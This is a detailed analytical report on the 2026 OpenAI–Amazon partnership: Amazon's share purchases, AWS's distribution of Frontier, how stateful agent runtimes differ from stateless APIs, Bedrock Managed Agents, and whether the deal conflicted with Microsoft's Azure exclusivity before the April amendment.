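OpenAI had confidentially filed for a public offering on 8 June, between the two reports. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's documents before investors can see them. The filing did not by itself trigger the payments. Under the letter, OpenAI first had to send Amazon a listing notice, and the money was not due until at least five business days after a public filing. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not settled on a date and thought a listing might still be a few months away.

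The size of the payments also suggests that Amazon acted by choice. Either the milestone or a listing would have required it to buy all the remaining shares, but in the second quarter it bought only a portion, as the voluntary route allowed. This is not conclusive, because the letter also allowed a partial purchase if the law temporarily prevented Amazon from buying the rest. But it fits a *Financial Times* report of 1 August, relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. According to that report, OpenAI received the last of the money that week although it had neither gone public nor reached the technical milestone.

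Amazon did not explain why it paid early. The *Financial Times*' sources said that Amazon agreed to put in the full amount only after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in April. This is plausible, since Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action over the Amazon deal, and Amazon would have had little reason to hurry while that was possible. Calcbench wrote in May that Amazon would have to provide only $15 billion unless OpenAI listed its shares or achieved AGI. That was roughly right about Amazon's obligation, but it overlooked Amazon's right to buy voluntarily, which was in the passage Calcbench quoted.

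Full payment ended the commitment, along with the rule that tied the $35 billion to the Joint Collaboration Agreement. If that agreement ended now, OpenAI would keep the whole investment under the published letter, which has no provision for returning shares or money in that case. Other ties remain, including OpenAI's commitment to buy computing from AWS and any penalties in the unpublished contracts. The *Financial Times* estimates that Amazon also owns about 5% of OpenAI, so Amazon would benefit a little from Frontier's success through any seller, but probably not enough to make it indifferent to losing those sales to Microsoft or Google.

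### What is unpublished

The companies have not disclosed several terms that would determine how much the exclusivity is worth:

- **Duration.** The companies call the partnership "multi-year" but do not give the length of the Frontier exclusivity. The date of 31 December 2028 applied only to the investment.
- **Territory.** OpenAI and Amazon wrote of serving businesses around the world, but did not state whether AWS's right covers every country.
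- **Exceptions.** The contract may exclude certain customers, such as governments or companies that had already bought Frontier. It may also define which firms count as cloud companies, how to treat marketplaces and consultancies, and whether later versions or similar products fall under the exclusivity.
- **Remedies.** It is unclear what AWS could claim if OpenAI let another cloud company sell Frontier. The equity letter capped monetary claims at the unpaid part of the $35 billion, but the cap did not apply to claims under the Joint Collaboration Agreement.
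- **Payment for exclusivity.** Amazon did not announce a fee. It does not seem to have hidden one in the price of its shares either, since GeekWire gives a single valuation for the whole funding round, in which SoftBank and Nvidia also invested. AWS could still have paid in other ways, for example with cheaper computing or by taking a smaller share of Frontier sales.

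## Where Frontier runs when it is bought through AWS

When OpenAI and Amazon announced that AWS would distribute Frontier, they did not say whose computers would run it for customers who bought it through AWS. Microsoft and OpenAI stated the same day that Azure would continue to host Frontier, and journalists gave three different accounts of how this fitted with sales through AWS. In February, the most likely plan was for Azure to host the Frontier application and for AWS to do some of the computing for its agents. None of the three companies appears to have confirmed this.

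Some of the confusion came from the terms "stateless" and "stateful", and some from journalists who sometimes mixed up Frontier with a separate product, the Stateful Runtime Environment.

### Stateless and stateful access

State is the information a task carries from one step to the next. A stateful system stores it, while the caller of a stateless API has to resend it.

Suppose the home insurer from the earlier examples uses a model to handle the $4,200 claim for a burst pipe. Its program asks the model to check that the policy covers the damage, then to compare the plumber's invoice with usual prices, then to draft the offer letter. The model answers the first two requests in 100 words each. With invented but plausible document lengths, the program would send these amounts:

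| Step | New material | Words sent to a stateless API | Words sent to a stateful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the policy | Instructions, claim and policy record (3,000 words) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Check the invoice | Invoice and list of usual prices (1,500 words) | 4,600 | 1,500 |
| Draft the letter | Request for a letter (100 words) | 4,800 | 100 |
| Total | 4,600 words | 12,400 | 4,600 |

With the stateless API, the second request has to contain everything from the first request, plus the model's first answer and the new documents. If the programmer left the policy record out of the third request, that request might not mention the $500 deductible, and the model could draft a letter offering $4,200 instead of $3,700.

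The stateful system keeps the policy details and the model's earlier answers in memory. It also keeps tool state, such as a record that the policy lookup succeeded and the price check is finished, so after a crash the agent can go straight to the letter. It stores permissions too, such as the limit on what the agent may pay out. If the adjuster who must approve the $3,700 is away until Monday, the system can hold the claim until then.

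The difference grows quickly with the length of the task. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 500 words, the caller sends 25,000 words to a stateful system but 637,500 to a stateless API, which needs the words from all earlier steps resent with each request.

The insurer could get the same result from a stateless API by writing the surrounding software itself. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) argues for a stateful system mainly on the grounds that it spares customers this work, including deciding how to handle errors and resume long tasks safely.

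### Why the distinction is blurred

A stateful system may still make a separate call to the model at every step. The model usually retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it fetches the stored history, adds the new material and sends the model a complete prompt. In the example, the insurer sends 4,600 words, but the system may well pass 12,400 words to the model across three calls. Each of those calls works like a call to a stateless API.

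A stateless service can also keep recently processed text between requests and reuse it when the same text arrives again. Amazon offers a 90% discount on this cached input for the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock. If all 7,800 repeated words in the example qualified, they would cost about as much as 780 new ones. A stateful system therefore probably saves programmers' time more than computing.

The model may also become harder to distinguish from its harness, the software that runs it in a loop, carries out its tool requests and returns the results. Sam Altman told the technology newsletter Stratechery that he no longer thinks of the harness and the model as entirely separable and expects them to come closer together.

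In their February joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that Azure would host "any stateless API calls" to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration with a third party, and they named Amazon as an example. If that phrase includes the calls a stateful system makes internally, an agent on AWS could keep its memory there but would have to send every prompt to Azure. If it includes only an interface that customers use directly, AWS could run the model as well.

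The narrower meaning seems more natural. In the same paragraph, the companies say customers can buy stateless APIs from Microsoft or OpenAI, and customers can't buy an internal call. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Altman also spoke of "our stateless API" remaining exclusive to Azure, as if it were one product. But the companies did not define the term in the statement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports that the Amazon deal raised legal concerns at Microsoft.

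### The Stateful Runtime Environment

In February, OpenAI described the Stateful Runtime Environment as a system that would run inside the customer's own AWS environment and carry an agent's "working context" from step to step. This context has four parts:

- **Memory and history.** For the insurer's agent, this would include the claim, the policy details and its conclusions so far.
- **Tool and workflow state.** The system would know which tools the agent had used, what they returned and which steps were still waiting for approval.
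- **Environment use.** OpenAI does not explain this term, but it probably covers the files and programs that the agent is working with.
- **Identity and permission boundaries.** These determine which systems the agent may use and what it may do in them.

OpenAI gave few technical details at the time. The material that AWS and Amazon have since published on Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, which is almost certainly the same product under a new name, explains more. Based on that material and on how harnesses normally work, the agent would handle the burst pipe claim roughly like this:

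1. The insurer's developers choose the agent's skills, memory rules and tools. They also choose the AWS computing service on which it will run.
2. The insurer's claims software sends the agent the new claim.
3. The harness combines the claim with the agent's instructions and any stored context, and sends them to an OpenAI model on Bedrock.
4. The model responds with a request to look up the policy. AWS's controls check whether this agent may read that database, and the harness fetches the record.
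5. The system stores the result, and the harness calls the model again with the record included. This loop continues until the letter is ready or the agent needs a person's approval.
6. AWS logs the agent's actions, so the insurer can later see what it read and changed.

Much of the supporting infrastructure comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. CIO Dive reported in February that the companies would integrate the new environment with AgentCore. AWS chief executive Matt Garman later described AgentCore to Stratechery as a set of building blocks, including memory, a safe place to run code and a way to set permissions. Customers can combine these blocks themselves and use them with any model. The AWS and OpenAI teams used some of the same blocks to build their joint product, so customers would not have to assemble them. A developer newsletter describes the harness as the loop and AgentCore as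 the runtime that hosts it (pumpingcode, in *The Runtime Is the Moat*).

The system uses the security controls that AWS customers already have. Each agent has an AWS identity with its own permissions, much as an employee or a program does. It works inside the customer's virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of AWS's network, which Garman said lets a company control what the agent can reach. The insurer could let the claims agent open the policy database but not the payroll system, and AWS would block any attempt by the agent to read payroll data.

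Altman told Stratechery that nobody had worked out whether an agent should use an employee's account, have its own, or log in as the employee while marking itself as an agent.

OpenAI did not specify in its February post where inference would take place. It wrote that the Stateful Runtime Environment would run "natively" in Bedrock and that OpenAI's models would power it, which suggests but does not confirm that inference would run on AWS. OpenAI and Amazon were a little more specific in the main partnership announcement, where they said the Trainium capacity in the deal would support demand for the Stateful Runtime Environment, Frontier and other advanced workloads.

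In an interview on 24 April, Garman told Stratechery that the models would run partly on Trainium and partly on GPUs, with more of the work moving to Trainium over time. By the end of the month, Amazon had also announced that all model inference would take place on Bedrock. The interview took place three days before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amended agreement, so AWS was already planning to run the models while the February terms were still publicly in force. OpenAI and AWS may have believed that calls inside a stateful system did not count as stateless API calls. They may also have expected the amendment, since OpenAI was presumably negotiating it by then.

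### Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents

AWS opened a limited preview of Managed Agents on 28 April. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) describes the service as a fast way to deploy OpenAI-powered agents that have their own identities and run in the customer's environment. Neither this notice nor Amazon's longer launch text mentions the Stateful Runtime Environment, so the companies did not formally announce that it had become Managed Agents.

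While discussing Managed Agents with Stratechery, Altman came close to equating it with the Stateful Runtime Environment (SRE) when he referred to building a new kind of agent "in the SRE". Both are also described as joint AWS and OpenAI developments that run on Bedrock, use AgentCore, and preserve an agent's context and permissions during long tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that the companies were now calling the February project Managed Agents, and Fierce Network's *AWS seizes on Microsoft’s OpenAI breakup with enterprise play* describes the new product as the realisation of the promised environment. There is little reason to doubt this, although AWS may not have delivered everything it originally planned.

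The product has three parts, according to *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*. Developers use a runtime layer to set the agent's skills, memory rules and access to tools. The agent runs in an environment layer on AWS computers, for example through Fargate, a service that runs software without customers having to manage servers. The customer's other programs communicate with the agent through an inference API.

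AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, identifies the harness as the one from Codex. OpenAI also offers a managed version of the same harness through its own *Agents API*, and in September it released the harness as open source, as 赛博禅心 (2026) reports in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*. AWS mainly adds the identity controls, the private network, the computing and the connection to data that customers already keep on AWS.

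The release took longer than the "few months" the companies had suggested in February. A limited preview is usually open only to customers the provider selects. On 1 June, when AWS made OpenAI's models and Codex generally available, it still described Managed Agents as "coming soon" and invited customers to fill in an interest form (AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*). On 23 September, Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Haranas (2026) that the work on the harness was an ongoing engineering project with OpenAI (*AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*).

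OpenAI then included Managed Agents among the launches at its annual developer conference on 29 September, according to 赛博禅心. The public preview, which is open to customers without selection, may have started then, but 赛博禅心 does not give the product's release status. OpenAI confirmed on 1 December that Managed Agents was in public preview, so it was still not generally available nine months after the February announcement.

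Managed Agents and Frontier are separate products, though both involve agents that remember their work. The companies listed the Stateful Runtime Environment and Frontier separately in February. In April, Stratechery asked Altman whether the new AWS product was connected with a layer that would link agents to a company's scattered data, and mentioned Frontier as a step in that direction. Altman answered that large customers were asking for a runtime for agents, a management layer that connects them to data and gives the company oversight, and a workspace for employees. Managed Agents mainly provides the runtime, while Frontier is closer to the management layer.

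Altman added that building the whole package would take more work. This is slightly surprising, since OpenAI had launched Frontier more than two months earlier, but it fits with Frontier's limited release. It also means the launch of Managed Agents is not evidence that AWS had begun to sell or host Frontier.

### The conflicting accounts from February and March

The best evidence on where Frontier would run is the February joint statement, in which Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that OpenAI's first-party products, "including Frontier, will continue to be hosted on Azure". They were responding to the announcement that AWS would sell Frontier, but they made no exception for customers who bought it there. OpenAI was a party to both contracts and knew what each one allowed.

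The statement has some weaknesses as evidence. Amazon did not join it. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to show that the new deal had not changed their partnership, so they had reason to emphasise what Azure kept. They also called Azure the "exclusive" cloud provider for stateless APIs but did not use that word about Frontier. Their sentence would still be literally true if OpenAI kept Frontier on Azure and AWS ran a second copy.

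GeekWire reads the joint statement in the more natural way, reporting that AWS would distribute Frontier but that the product would remain on Microsoft's infrastructure. GeekWire had studied Amazon's filings closely, but they do not establish where Frontier runs, and the joint statement seems to be its only basis for this point. The article therefore offers a sensible interpretation of the statement but no additional evidence.

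VentureBeat gives nearly the opposite account. According to its corrected article, Frontier runs on Azure when a customer buys it from OpenAI, but runs entirely on AWS when a customer buys it through AWS. VentureBeat corrected the article on 9 March, ten days after the announcement, because it had misstated where customers could access Frontier's "stateful runtime" and what the runtime was for. The correction gives the account some weight, since someone at one of the companies may have pointed out the errors.

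However, VentureBeat does not name a source for the claim or explain who prompted the correction. The correction also treats the stateful runtime as part of Frontier, although OpenAI and Amazon had announced them separately. The article reports that the Frontier application will continue to run on Azure, which is consistent with its claim about AWS only if there will be two copies of Frontier.

InfoQ, a news site for software developers, gives a third account. *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* reports that customers who buy Frontier through AWS run inference on Bedrock, while those who buy it directly still use Azure. This claim is narrower than VentureBeat's because it places only the model on AWS. InfoQ doesn't give a source for it either. InfoQ also writes that AWS gained distribution rights for stateful runtime environments. The February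 announcement gave AWS those rights for Frontier, so InfoQ may have confused the two products.

InfoQ's claim nevertheless has some support, because OpenAI and Amazon named Frontier among the workloads that the Trainium capacity would support. Trainium chips are for training and running AI models, not for ordinary business software such as a page where a manager sets permissions, so OpenAI seems to have intended AWS to do some of Frontier's inference. OpenAI did not say that this would apply only to customers who bought through AWS, and it could have sent direct customers' requests to the same chips.

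GeekWire and InfoQ could both be right. "Hosted" in the joint statement might refer only to the Frontier application, which holds the connections to company data, the permission rules and the test results, and not to every call an agent makes to a model. Software on one cloud can easily use a model on another. Garman told Stratechery that some AWS customers already ran agents with AgentCore on AWS while calling OpenAI's models outside it. OpenAI had also designed Frontier's agents so they could run in a customer's own cloud.

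Under a split of this kind, Azure's right to host stateless API calls would have meant that Bedrock could run the inference only inside a stateful system, unless Microsoft had agreed to an exception. The Stateful Runtime Environment would have been an obvious way to meet that condition, since an AWS customer could manage an agent in Frontier while the agent worked in the environment on Bedrock. This would also explain why journalists found the two products hard to separate. But this is inferred, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has described such a connection.

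VentureBeat's account is harder to reconcile with the joint statement. If AWS was going to run a complete second copy of Frontier, Microsoft and OpenAI left out the most important fact about its hosting. Amazon would also have had good reason to advertise the copy, but it did not. Microsoft may have preferred not to mention it, and Amazon may have been waiting for a launch date, but a full copy on AWS is still the least likely of the three accounts of the February plan.

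The amendment of 27 April removed this contractual obstacle by allowing OpenAI to serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI and Amazon do not appear to have announced that Frontier has moved or that AWS runs a copy of it.

### One request under each account

Suppose the insurer has bought Frontier through AWS and keeps its policy records there, and an adjuster asks the claims agent to prepare an offer for the burst pipe. The table shows whose computers would handle the data at each step under each account. The InfoQ column combines that outlet's claim about inference with the joint statement, and assumes that the agent itself runs on AWS.

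| Step | GeekWire: Frontier stays on Azure | VentureBeat: everything runs on AWS | InfoQ: inference runs on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier receives the adjuster's request | Microsoft | AWS | Microsoft |
| Frontier checks the agent's permissions and finds the relevant context | Microsoft | AWS | Microsoft |
| The agent reads the policy record | AWS, then Microsoft | AWS | AWS |
| The model calculates the offer and drafts the letter | Microsoft | AWS | AWS |
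| Frontier logs the work and updates the agent's memory | Microsoft | AWS | Microsoft, and possibly AWS |
| The adjuster receives the letter | Microsoft | AWS | Microsoft |

The table shows who supplies the computers, not who operates the software. OpenAI would presumably still operate Frontier on Azure. The February announcement does not specify whether OpenAI or AWS would operate a copy on AWS.

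According to GeekWire's account, AWS sells the product and sends the bill, but a copy of the policy record goes to Azure. That copy might include the policyholder's name, address and claims history. The insurer could send less of the record to Azure by running the agent in its own AWS account, as Frontier allows. A program there could open the full record and send the model only the dates of cover, the deductible and the invoice, without the name or address. The dates, deductible and invoice would still go to Azure, because the model runs there.

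If VentureBeat is right, the policy record never has to leave AWS. AWS would then both sell and host Frontier, as many customers who buy software through their cloud provider would probably assume.

With the split arrangement, the model can read the whole record without any of it leaving AWS, but some information may reach Azure through Frontier's management functions. If the insurer uses Frontier to score the agent's letters for accuracy, it has to receive the letters, which contain the policyholder's name and the amount of the offer. The same applies to detailed logs and to memories that the agent keeps for later claims. How much information would move from AWS to Azure depends on what Frontier stores centrally, which OpenAI has not published.

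The companies have documented the data's route much better for Managed Agents. AWS states on the product page that both the agent runtime and model inference stay inside AWS, and Garman told Stratechery that the customer's data stays within its virtual private cloud and the Bedrock environment. An insurer that used Managed Agents for the same claim would have a written description of where its data went, but Managed Agents is not the product that AWS has the exclusive right to distribute.

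## Whether the AWS deal conflicted with Microsoft's rights

When OpenAI and Amazon made their deal in February 2026, Microsoft had an exclusive right to provide OpenAI's API through Azure. Whether the deal conflicted with that right depends largely on the meaning of "API product", a term that Microsoft and OpenAI used publicly but did not define. Microsoft reportedly considered suing, but it and OpenAI changed their agreement in April, before any court had ruled.

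### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced the relevant terms on 28 October 2025. The agreement also settled Microsoft's support for turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The companies published a summary, not the contract. These parts of it bear on the AWS deal:

- OpenAI could now develop "some products" jointly with third parties.
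- API products developed in this way would be "exclusive to Azure".
- OpenAI could serve non-API products from any cloud.
- Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. Those rights would be exclusive until AGI, and so would Azure's right to the API. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing.
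- OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

GeekWire describes the $250 billion purchase as what OpenAI gave in exchange for its new freedoms. That reading is reasonable because OpenAI and Microsoft announced the purchase and the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal in the same sentence, though they did not call it an exchange. The amount is well above the $138 billion that OpenAI has committed to AWS, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not say what period it covers.

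Without the right of first refusal, Microsoft had no obvious grounds to object to OpenAI buying computing from AWS. The dispute was about what AWS would offer its own customers, where the rule on API products matters most. That rule has at least three possible meanings. Suppose the home insurer from the earlier examples uses an agent service on AWS to handle water damage claims.

- An API product could be one that OpenAI mainly offers as an API. The insurer is paying for a system that remembers a claim, uses tools and waits for approvals, so the agent service probably wouldn't qualify.
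- It could be any product that a customer's software reaches through an API. The insurer's claims software would send new claims to the agent that way, so the service would qualify.
- It could be any product that calls a model through an API behind the scenes. The service would qualify again, along with nearly everything else that developers build on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI reportedly took the narrowest view of Microsoft's rights. According to Turner in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*, OpenAI held that it could make new products with third parties unless those products crossed the "red line" of being primarily offered as an API. The word "primarily" is not in the October announcement. It may come from the unpublished contract, which would make OpenAI's position much stronger, or be OpenAI's own interpretation.

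### The argument for a breach

Microsoft has not published a legal argument, but the reported complaint amounts to this:

1. Access to OpenAI's models by API is exclusive to Azure.
2. An agent service on AWS gives customers access to those models.
3. Therefore the service must run through Azure, or it breaks the agreement.

The argument is incomplete because a service can give people access to OpenAI's models without being an API, as ChatGPT does. Microsoft would have to show that the agent service gives customers access by API, or by something so close to an API that the difference doesn't matter.

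The claim that API access was exclusive to Azure is mostly right, but under the October terms, OpenAI could provide its API to US national security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models that met certain criteria, and Bedrock already offered some of OpenAI's. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that AWS customers would get customised versions of open-weight models too. Microsoft would have had little reason to object to those models.

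The word "stateless" is a bigger problem for Microsoft. In October, the companies announced Azure's exclusivity over the API without limiting it to any type of API. In the February joint statement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that Azure was the exclusive cloud for *stateless* APIs, which treat each request as separate, and that the terms announced in October had not changed. If both claims were accurate, Microsoft's exclusive right had never covered stateful APIs.

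OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same term on the day of the announcement. When CNBC (2026) asked him how long Amazon's exclusivity over the stateful product would last, he did not give a length but compared it to OpenAI's long "stateless API exclusivity" with Microsoft, and said there was something nice about aligning with one partner on a piece of technology. OpenAI apparently thought it could give stateless access to one cloud company and a stateful product to another.

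Some journalists left out the qualification. Tanna's Reuters article, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, describes the joint statement as keeping Azure the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's models. If Microsoft and OpenAI had written that, AWS could not have run the models and Microsoft would have had an easy case.

### Whether an agent service is an API in disguise

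OpenAI's main reply was that the Stateful Runtime Environment, the agent system it was building with AWS, was a new product and not another way to reach the API. According to Turner, OpenAI maintained that the deal gave no backdoor access to its stateless models. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* similarly treats a runtime environment as outside Microsoft's right.

TechSpot reported that Microsoft answered that nobody could build a working business system of this size without underlying stateless API calls. This is broadly correct as a description of the technology, since a stateful system usually makes a separate call to the model at each step. But the customer never makes those calls, and it is unclear whether the contract covered them.

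OpenAI's use of AWS for ChatGPT is a good reason to think that the Frontier deal did not conflict with Microsoft's rights. On 3 November 2025, OpenAI announced that it would run ChatGPT partly on AWS. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explains that an ordinary chatbot only seems to remember a conversation, because the model processes all of it again whenever the user adds a question. If every internal call to a model had to go to Azure, OpenAI would have announced a plan that breached its agreement with Microsoft less than a week after announcing the agreement.

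Microsoft could reply that ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, while the February joint statement has a specific rule for collaborations. Under that rule, Azure would host any stateless API calls that a collaboration produced. This rule helps Microsoft more than anything else in the published documents. On a broad reading, it covers an agent's internal calls to the model. The October rule on non-API products would still have some effect, because AWS could host everything except the model. On a narrow reading, the February rule only required AWS not to offer its customers a stateless API.

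OpenAI seems to have relied on the narrow reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights* cites a report from The Information that the runtime environment would run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS, without using the versions Microsoft hosted. AWS would not sell direct access to the models, but would sell tools for building applications with them. If this is accurate, OpenAI did not plan to avoid a breach by sending requests to Azure, so its defence depended on the service not being an API product.

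The difference mattered financially. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, said in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) that if Frontier only coordinates agents and sends their API calls to a model on Azure, Microsoft gets paid for that usage. Suppose the insurer pays $100,000 a month for its agents, including $60,000 for running the model. Azure supplies the computing behind that $60,000 on the broad reading, while AWS supplies it on the narrow reading.

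Microsoft would have earned something in either case. In the joint statement, the companies wrote that their revenue-sharing arrangement had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. That share would have reduced Microsoft's loss, but a customer on Azure might also have bought other services from Microsoft.

OpenAI's position would also have been harder to defend if customers had used the new service like the old API. The insurer could set up an agent with no tools or memory, send it one plumber's report, ask for a summary, and get about the same result as from a stateless API. OpenAI and AWS could have tried to block such uses, or argued that the product's main purpose was different. But if most customers had used it this way, the claim that there was no backdoor would not have been very convincing.

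Amazon apparently took the risk seriously. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Amazon told its staff to describe the runtime environment with phrases such as "powered by" or "integrates with", and never to say that it "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it. The companies' public wording fits this guidance. OpenAI wrote that AWS customers would have access to the runtime environment, "powered by OpenAI models", and Amazon told the SEC that the collaboration covered "services using OpenAI models". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was a little less careful, telling CNBC that having its "offerings available in bedrock" would help OpenAI.

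The instructions to staff are weak evidence of a breach, even though they look bad. A company trying in good faith to comply with a contract would also tell its salespeople not to describe the product as something the contract prohibits. A court would probably have paid more attention to what the product did.

### What the February joint statement conceded

Microsoft and OpenAI also wrote in the joint statement that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements", and that Microsoft was excited to see what OpenAI and Amazon would build. If Microsoft later sued, these statements would make it hard to argue that the partnership itself was a breach.

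The joint statement welcomed the partnership, but this doesn't show that Microsoft had approved every product the partnership might produce. The statement also included the rule about stateless calls, and AWS and OpenAI had not yet built the runtime environment. Microsoft could have accepted the collaboration and objected to its design without contradicting itself.

The word "always" is also hard to take literally. According to GeekWire, OpenAI could not develop products jointly with third parties until the October agreement, and the companies announced in October that it could "now" do so. The companies may have meant only that the agreements in force in February allowed such collaborations.

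Microsoft might also have argued that AWS would be using intellectual property licensed exclusively to Microsoft if it ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. The companies wrote in their joint statement that Microsoft kept an exclusive licence to intellectual property across OpenAI's models and products. This argument seems weaker than the one about APIs, because the October terms let OpenAI serve non-API products from any cloud, and that right would be of little use if the licence prevented other clouds from running them. Bickley thought the joint statement implied that stateful models might be outside the exclusive licence, but he called the overall agreement convoluted and suspected that the companies had deliberately left its boundaries unclear.

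### Frontier as a separate case

The legal question was different for Frontier than for the runtime environment, although many journalists treated the two as one product. TechSpot, for example, describes the runtime environment as something OpenAI was building for Frontier.

OpenAI developed Frontier itself and AWS was only going to distribute it, so the October rule on API products developed with third parties does not obviously apply. The published terms also did not give Microsoft an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's other products. If Azure hosted Frontier, as Microsoft and OpenAI announced in February, AWS could have sold it to Microsoft's customers without breaking any published term, and Microsoft would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

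Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that all of Frontier would stay on Azure. Axios first reported that Microsoft would serve Frontier customers whichever company they bought from. It then corrected the article to say that Bedrock would handle inference for customers who bought from Amazon, while Azure would serve those who bought from OpenAI. This supports InfoQ's similar account, though Axios does not name a source either.

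If Axios is right, part of Frontier was going to run on AWS even though OpenAI and Microsoft had announced that Azure would continue to host it. OpenAI could have argued that "hosting" meant the Frontier application and not the model. It would then have faced the same objection about stateless calls that applied to the runtime environment, and the October terms would have supported its position less because Frontier was not a joint product.

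Axios also reports that Amazon could offer custom versions of OpenAI's models directly. Selling them to developers through an ordinary API would have been the clearest breach, unless they were open-weight models. OpenAI and Amazon said the custom models were for Amazon's own customer-facing products and did not announce a plan to sell them through an API.

### The reported threat to sue

The possibility of a conflict was public from the start. On 27 February, Axios warned that OpenAI and Amazon had to make their service usable without violating Microsoft's agreement.

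On 18 March, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to Tanna's summary, Microsoft executives believed the plan to offer Frontier through AWS was not feasible and would violate the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, if not the letter. One source said Microsoft knew its contract and would sue if they broke it. The companies were in talks to resolve the matter without a lawsuit before Frontier launched.

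All of this came from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. TechSpot calls the main source a Microsoft insider and Tom's Hardware calls them an employee, but the *Financial Times* described them as "a person familiar with Microsoft's position", which could also fit an outside lawyer or adviser. The source may have wanted to put pressure on OpenAI during the talks. The threat was conditional, which suggests that Microsoft did not think a breach had happened yet.

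Microsoft was milder in public, saying it was confident that OpenAI understood and respected the importance of meeting its legal obligation. Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft said this to the *Financial Times*, while The Decoder attributes the same words to a spokesperson speaking to The Information. The Decoder thought they sounded more like a warning than an expression of confidence. TechSpot notes that Microsoft did not deny considering legal action. Amazon and OpenAI declined to comment.

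Microsoft would have had difficulty winning a case based on the "spirit" of the agreement. American courts generally expect the parties to a contract to act in good faith, but they are reluctant to use this duty to add restrictions that two large companies could have written into the contract themselves. If Microsoft's executives did describe the problem this way, some of them may have doubted that the contract's wording supported their position.

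When Microsoft claimed that the plan was not feasible, it probably meant that OpenAI could not build the system without making stateless calls on AWS. AWS later launched Managed Agents, which runs both the agents and OpenAI's models on AWS, so the system was clearly possible to build. But the launch does not disprove Microsoft's claim, because by then OpenAI was free to make stateless calls on AWS.

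Both sides had good reasons to settle. Business Today points out that a legal battle could have complicated OpenAI's plan to list its shares. That would have hurt Microsoft too, because its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October. Microsoft also needed OpenAI to be able to pay for the $250 billion of Azure services. Bickley expected the companies to negotiate a solution and called Microsoft's response normal for such disputes, but he advised early customers to be cautious.

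### The April memo

In an April memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, explained why the company wanted more freedom. Quartz reports that CNBC saw the memo, and GeekWire reports that it went out over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) covered it on Monday, 13 April.

Dresser wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many of them was Bedrock. Dresser described demand since the Amazon announcement as "frankly staggering" and wrote that OpenAI was working hard to make AWS a large distribution channel.

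The memo is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the anonymous quotations are of Microsoft's, because its author is named and was responsible for sales. It also differs from the joint statement of six weeks earlier, in which OpenAI called the Microsoft partnership "strong and central". But it does little to show whether there was a breach. An exclusive contract is supposed to limit sales through competitors, and OpenAI could resent the limit while obeying it. The demand was also probably more interest than revenue, since AWS had not yet offered even a limited preview of the new services.

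### An unresolved legal question

Microsoft does not appear to have sued OpenAI or Amazon over the deal. BTW Media looked for a public court filing or ruling and found neither. A private claim is still possible, since companies often agree to settle contract disputes through confidential arbitration.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a proposed class action in which ChatGPT users claim that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration. The users object to the exclusivity itself, so the case does not address whether OpenAI broke it.

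On 27 April, 40 days after the *Financial Times* report, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment that lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. Axios reported the AWS launch the next day. AWS therefore does not seem to have offered the disputed service publicly while the old terms applied. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that OpenAI broke their agreement by signing the Amazon contract, or by making clear that it intended to break their agreement. But a court would have had no product on sale whose design it could examine.

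The amendment does not show which side was right. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft received a financial concession in exchange for its exclusive right to sell the models. That suggests the right was worth something, but companies also pay to settle claims they expect to defeat. Microsoft had other reasons to compromise. Wes Miller (2026), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, thought the change would help distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

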